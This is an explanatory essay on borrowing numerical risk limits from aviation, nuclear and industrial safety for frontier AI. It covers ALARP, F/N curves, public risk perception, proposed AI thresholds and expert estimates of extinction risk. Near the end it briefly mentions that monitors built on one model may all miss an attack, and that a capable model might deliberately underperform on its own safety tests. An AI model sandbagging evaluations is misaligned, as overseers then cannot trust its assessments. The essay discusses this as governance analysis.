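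An operator who meets a British limit must still keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). For such comparisons, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, and at more for risks that people particularly dislike. Nuclear regulators in Britain treat a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

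The aviation limit is easy to misquote. It applies to each type of failure that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely. European certification guidance explains its origin. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

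1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for AI developers, gives the accepted frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents as one per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. But that limit applies to a single failure. The limit for all of an aircraft's systems combined is a hundred times higher, and regulators derived it from an overall accident rate a thousand times higher than the single-failure limit.

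Any limit on risk from AI would raise the same problem of scope. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. This raised the total allowed only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit is more than three times each old one. Similarly, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each AI model would allow far more risk than the same limit for the whole industry.

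### Stricter limits for larger disasters

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish 1,000 accidents that each kill one person from one accident that kills 1,000. Many regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested an early version in 1967 that tied the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release.

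Later versions count deaths. Engineers draw the limit as a line on an F/N diagram, where F is the yearly frequency of events that kill N people or more. A typical line has the form:

F(N) ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ

C sets the overall strictness, and a sets how quickly the limit tightens as deaths increase. If a is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. If a is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer, which reflects a special aversion to large disasters. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed a milder weighting that would have raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that one accident with 1,000 deaths counted as about 4,000 deaths. The commission left this weighting out of its final goals.

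Regulators agree much less about limits on societal risk than about limits on individual risk. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. If AI developers copied a limit from another industry, it could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which one they chose.

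These lines were never meant to cover human extinction. Under the British rule, a risk of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year. If that limit kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, a risk of killing all eight billion people would be unacceptable above about 1 in 80 billion a year. Humanity's long survival shows only that the natural extinction risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. The natural risk alone might therefore be almost a million times the limit, and no developer could show that its models met such a limit.

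### Why an accepted risk may not be acceptable

The theory behind many of these limits goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. In a 1969 article, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance between risks and benefits through trial and error. If so, existing death rates would show what level of risk people consider acceptable.

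Starr compared the deaths per hour of various activities with their monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and got quite different relationships, which suggests that the exact numbers depended on his methods.

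In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption that society already strikes an optimal balance between risks and benefits. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. They also saw little relationship between an activity's risks and its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with an optimal balance.

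The participants accepted more risk for greater benefits, but they would also tolerate more from activities that were voluntary, familiar and well understood, and less from those that inspired dread. The sample was too small and unrepresentative for a regulator to base a numerical risk limit on it. But an AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar, involuntary and dreaded, so people would probably demand a much lower risk from AI than they accept from cars.

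A risk that people accept may still be unacceptable, for the simpler reason that they don't know about it or can't avoid it. HSE explicitly distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept it when they take it "pretty well as it is". All of HSE's upper limits mark what is barely tolerable.

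The number of deaths isn't always decisive either. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities for the young. It did so even though the Health and Safety Commission had noted in its consultation that the historical risk of death was low. The public expected an especially high standard of care from organisations that look after children.

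Accepted levels also change with politics. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reported in July that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to drop the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". The agency was responding to an executive order that criticised its scientific model of radiation risk, but it kept that model. Anyone who judges AI against nuclear rules therefore has to specify which year's rules they mean.

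### Numerical limits proposed for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from AI would be intolerable. Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues propose starting from a risk threshold instead, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They recommend three steps:

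1. Decide how much risk is too much.
2. Work backward to the model capabilities that would exceed that risk without better safeguards.
3. Use mainly those capability thresholds to make decisions, because testing a model is more reliable than estimating the risk it poses.

The limit also needs a time period and a list of the harms that count. A twelve-month period would suit company planning, but it would leave out an attack by a terrorist group that needs several years to develop a weapon.

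*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* illustrates what a risk limit could look like with the example of at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be a very lax standard, since a 10% chance each year amounts to a 65% chance of at least one such attack within ten years.

Legislators have so far specified how severe a harm must be, without saying what probability of it is tolerable. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers suggest converting companies' thresholds to a common unit, the expected extra harm per year, adjusted for how a company releases the model. The same model would then count as more dangerous if released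 with open weights than if offered through a monitored service. Most of the inputs to this calculation are still the researchers' own assumptions.

Even a limit on severity needs a justification. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined an early Anthropic policy that defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh objected that nobody had explained why the threshold was set at that level, and that a company could argue for a higher death toll to keep its own system below the threshold.

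AI developers still rarely state a risk tolerance. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The company only implied its tolerance, in phrases such as "severe public safety risks". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that because society has not agreed on a tolerance, developers can borrow safety engineering terms for thresholds that nobody can verify.

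Surveys of the public could help to fill this gap, but pollsters would have to ask how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, as Fischhoff and colleagues did. People who agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority haven't said how much of that risk they would tolerate. Pollsters would also have to allow for how greatly answers differ when people are asked for odds instead of percentages.

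### Expert estimates beside the limits

In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so the table treats the risk as spread evenly over a century. It also includes the superforecasters' median from the 2022 tournament, a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100.

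If an event kills everyone, its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it, so it is directly comparable to limits on individual risk.

| Estimate | Yearly equivalent | Against 1 in 10,000 (British public limit) | Against 1 in 100,000 (MEM, new British nuclear stations) | Against 1 in 2 million (US nuclear goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 5% | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times the limit | 51 times | About 1,000 times |
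| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 | Half the limit | 5 times | About 100 times |

The first row somewhat overstates the risk of death, because people could survive disempowerment. But if the whole 5% fell within the next 20 years, the yearly risk in that period would be five times higher. The medians also hide extreme disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried, though that doesn't show which group is right.

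### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers check that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours by measuring how often components fail and combining the results. If an aircraft has three independent backups that each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. Confirming the limit through test flights alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, by the rule of three.

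AI developers lack comparable failure rates, and they can't safely assume that their safeguards fail independently. Three monitors built on the same model may all miss the same attack. Suppose that once one monitor has failed, each of the others has a 10% chance of failing too. The chance that all three fail is then 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than if they failed independently.

Nuclear engineers have a milder version of this problem. They can't reliably predict how often operators will misunderstand a reactor, as they did at Three Mile Island when they switched off the emergency cooling. HSE judged that these unquantified human factors would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold in a well-designed plant. That judgement rested on decades of operating experience and on designs that need no human action for the first half hour after a shutdown. Nobody has a similar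 basis for saying how far off an estimate of AI risk could be.

The risk of deliberate attacks is even harder to measure. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The American nuclear goals therefore include no number for the danger that most resembles AI misuse. Unlike worn equipment, an attacker studies the safety system for weaknesses and can change methods after each failure. Collman and colleagues add that a highly capable model might undermine its own assessment by deliberately doing badly on tests.

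AI also differs from nuclear power in who bears the risk. The NRC can define the area at risk around a reactor, and the people living there can vote for the government that appoints the regulator. An AI catastrophe could reach people in every country, including many who get little from the technology. HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerability belong to "the people who have to bear the risks". For AI, most of those people live outside the jurisdiction of any regulator that could set the limit.

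AI's benefits are also unusually hard to weigh. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation to decide how much benefit justifies one death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that much of AI's value, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear as revenue. That would justify a somewhat looser limit than one based on revenue, but nobody has worked out how much looser.

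The most serious problem with applying industrial risk limits to AI is that an average risk doesn't show whether people would die separately or all at once. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths a year. That could mean 800,000 separate fatal accidents every year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone dies. In the first case, people can learn from the early accidents, compensate the families and withdraw the faulty product. Aviation depends on this kind of correction. After extinction, nobody would be left to make corrections, so an individual risk limit that is reasonable for factories would be much too lenient for AI.

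### Is a rough limit better than none?

One objection to numerical limits is that they encourage false precision. A company that has to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 has a strong incentive to produce an estimate of 1 in 110,000, and with so little data it could probably defend the figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that limits inform decisions about AI, not determine them, until estimates improve. They also suggest that different experts estimate each step of an attack separately, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate.

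Supporters of a common risk limit argue mainly that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. Without a limit set in advance, a company can estimate the risk first and then decide it is acceptable. A common limit also exposes inconsistencies, such as a developer tolerating a hundred times more expected deaths from biological attacks than from cyberattacks.

The nuclear experience gives this reply some support. In 1987 the NRC's advisers acknowledged that nobody could calculate risk precisely, but argued that regulators and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals than without them. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough, not to license individual plants. The agency found that some of its past decisions were generally consistent with the 1983 version of the goals. This is encouraging, but it also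 suggests that the goals would have changed few of those decisions.

The NRC had less success when it tried to make every goal precise. In 1986 it proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and its staff spent years trying to define "large". They found that any definition would make the rule several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and gave up in 1993. The staff turned to two simpler measures: a reactor core should suffer severe damage less than once in 10,000 years, and the containment building should fail in no more than a tenth of those cases. Koessler and colleagues propose using capability thresholds in a similar way for AI, as measurable stand-ins for a risk that is too hard to estimate directly.

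A rough limit is most useful when the estimates are far from it. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, the median estimates of AI researchers and superforecasters both exceed it, so a regulator wouldn't have to choose between them even though they differ about tenfold. A developer who agrees with LeCun could still claim to meet the limit. Collman and colleagues would have that developer publish its risk estimate, even if it is a guess, and revise it as evidence arrives. Others could then check the reasoning behind the estimate, which they can't do when a company says only that its risks are acceptable.
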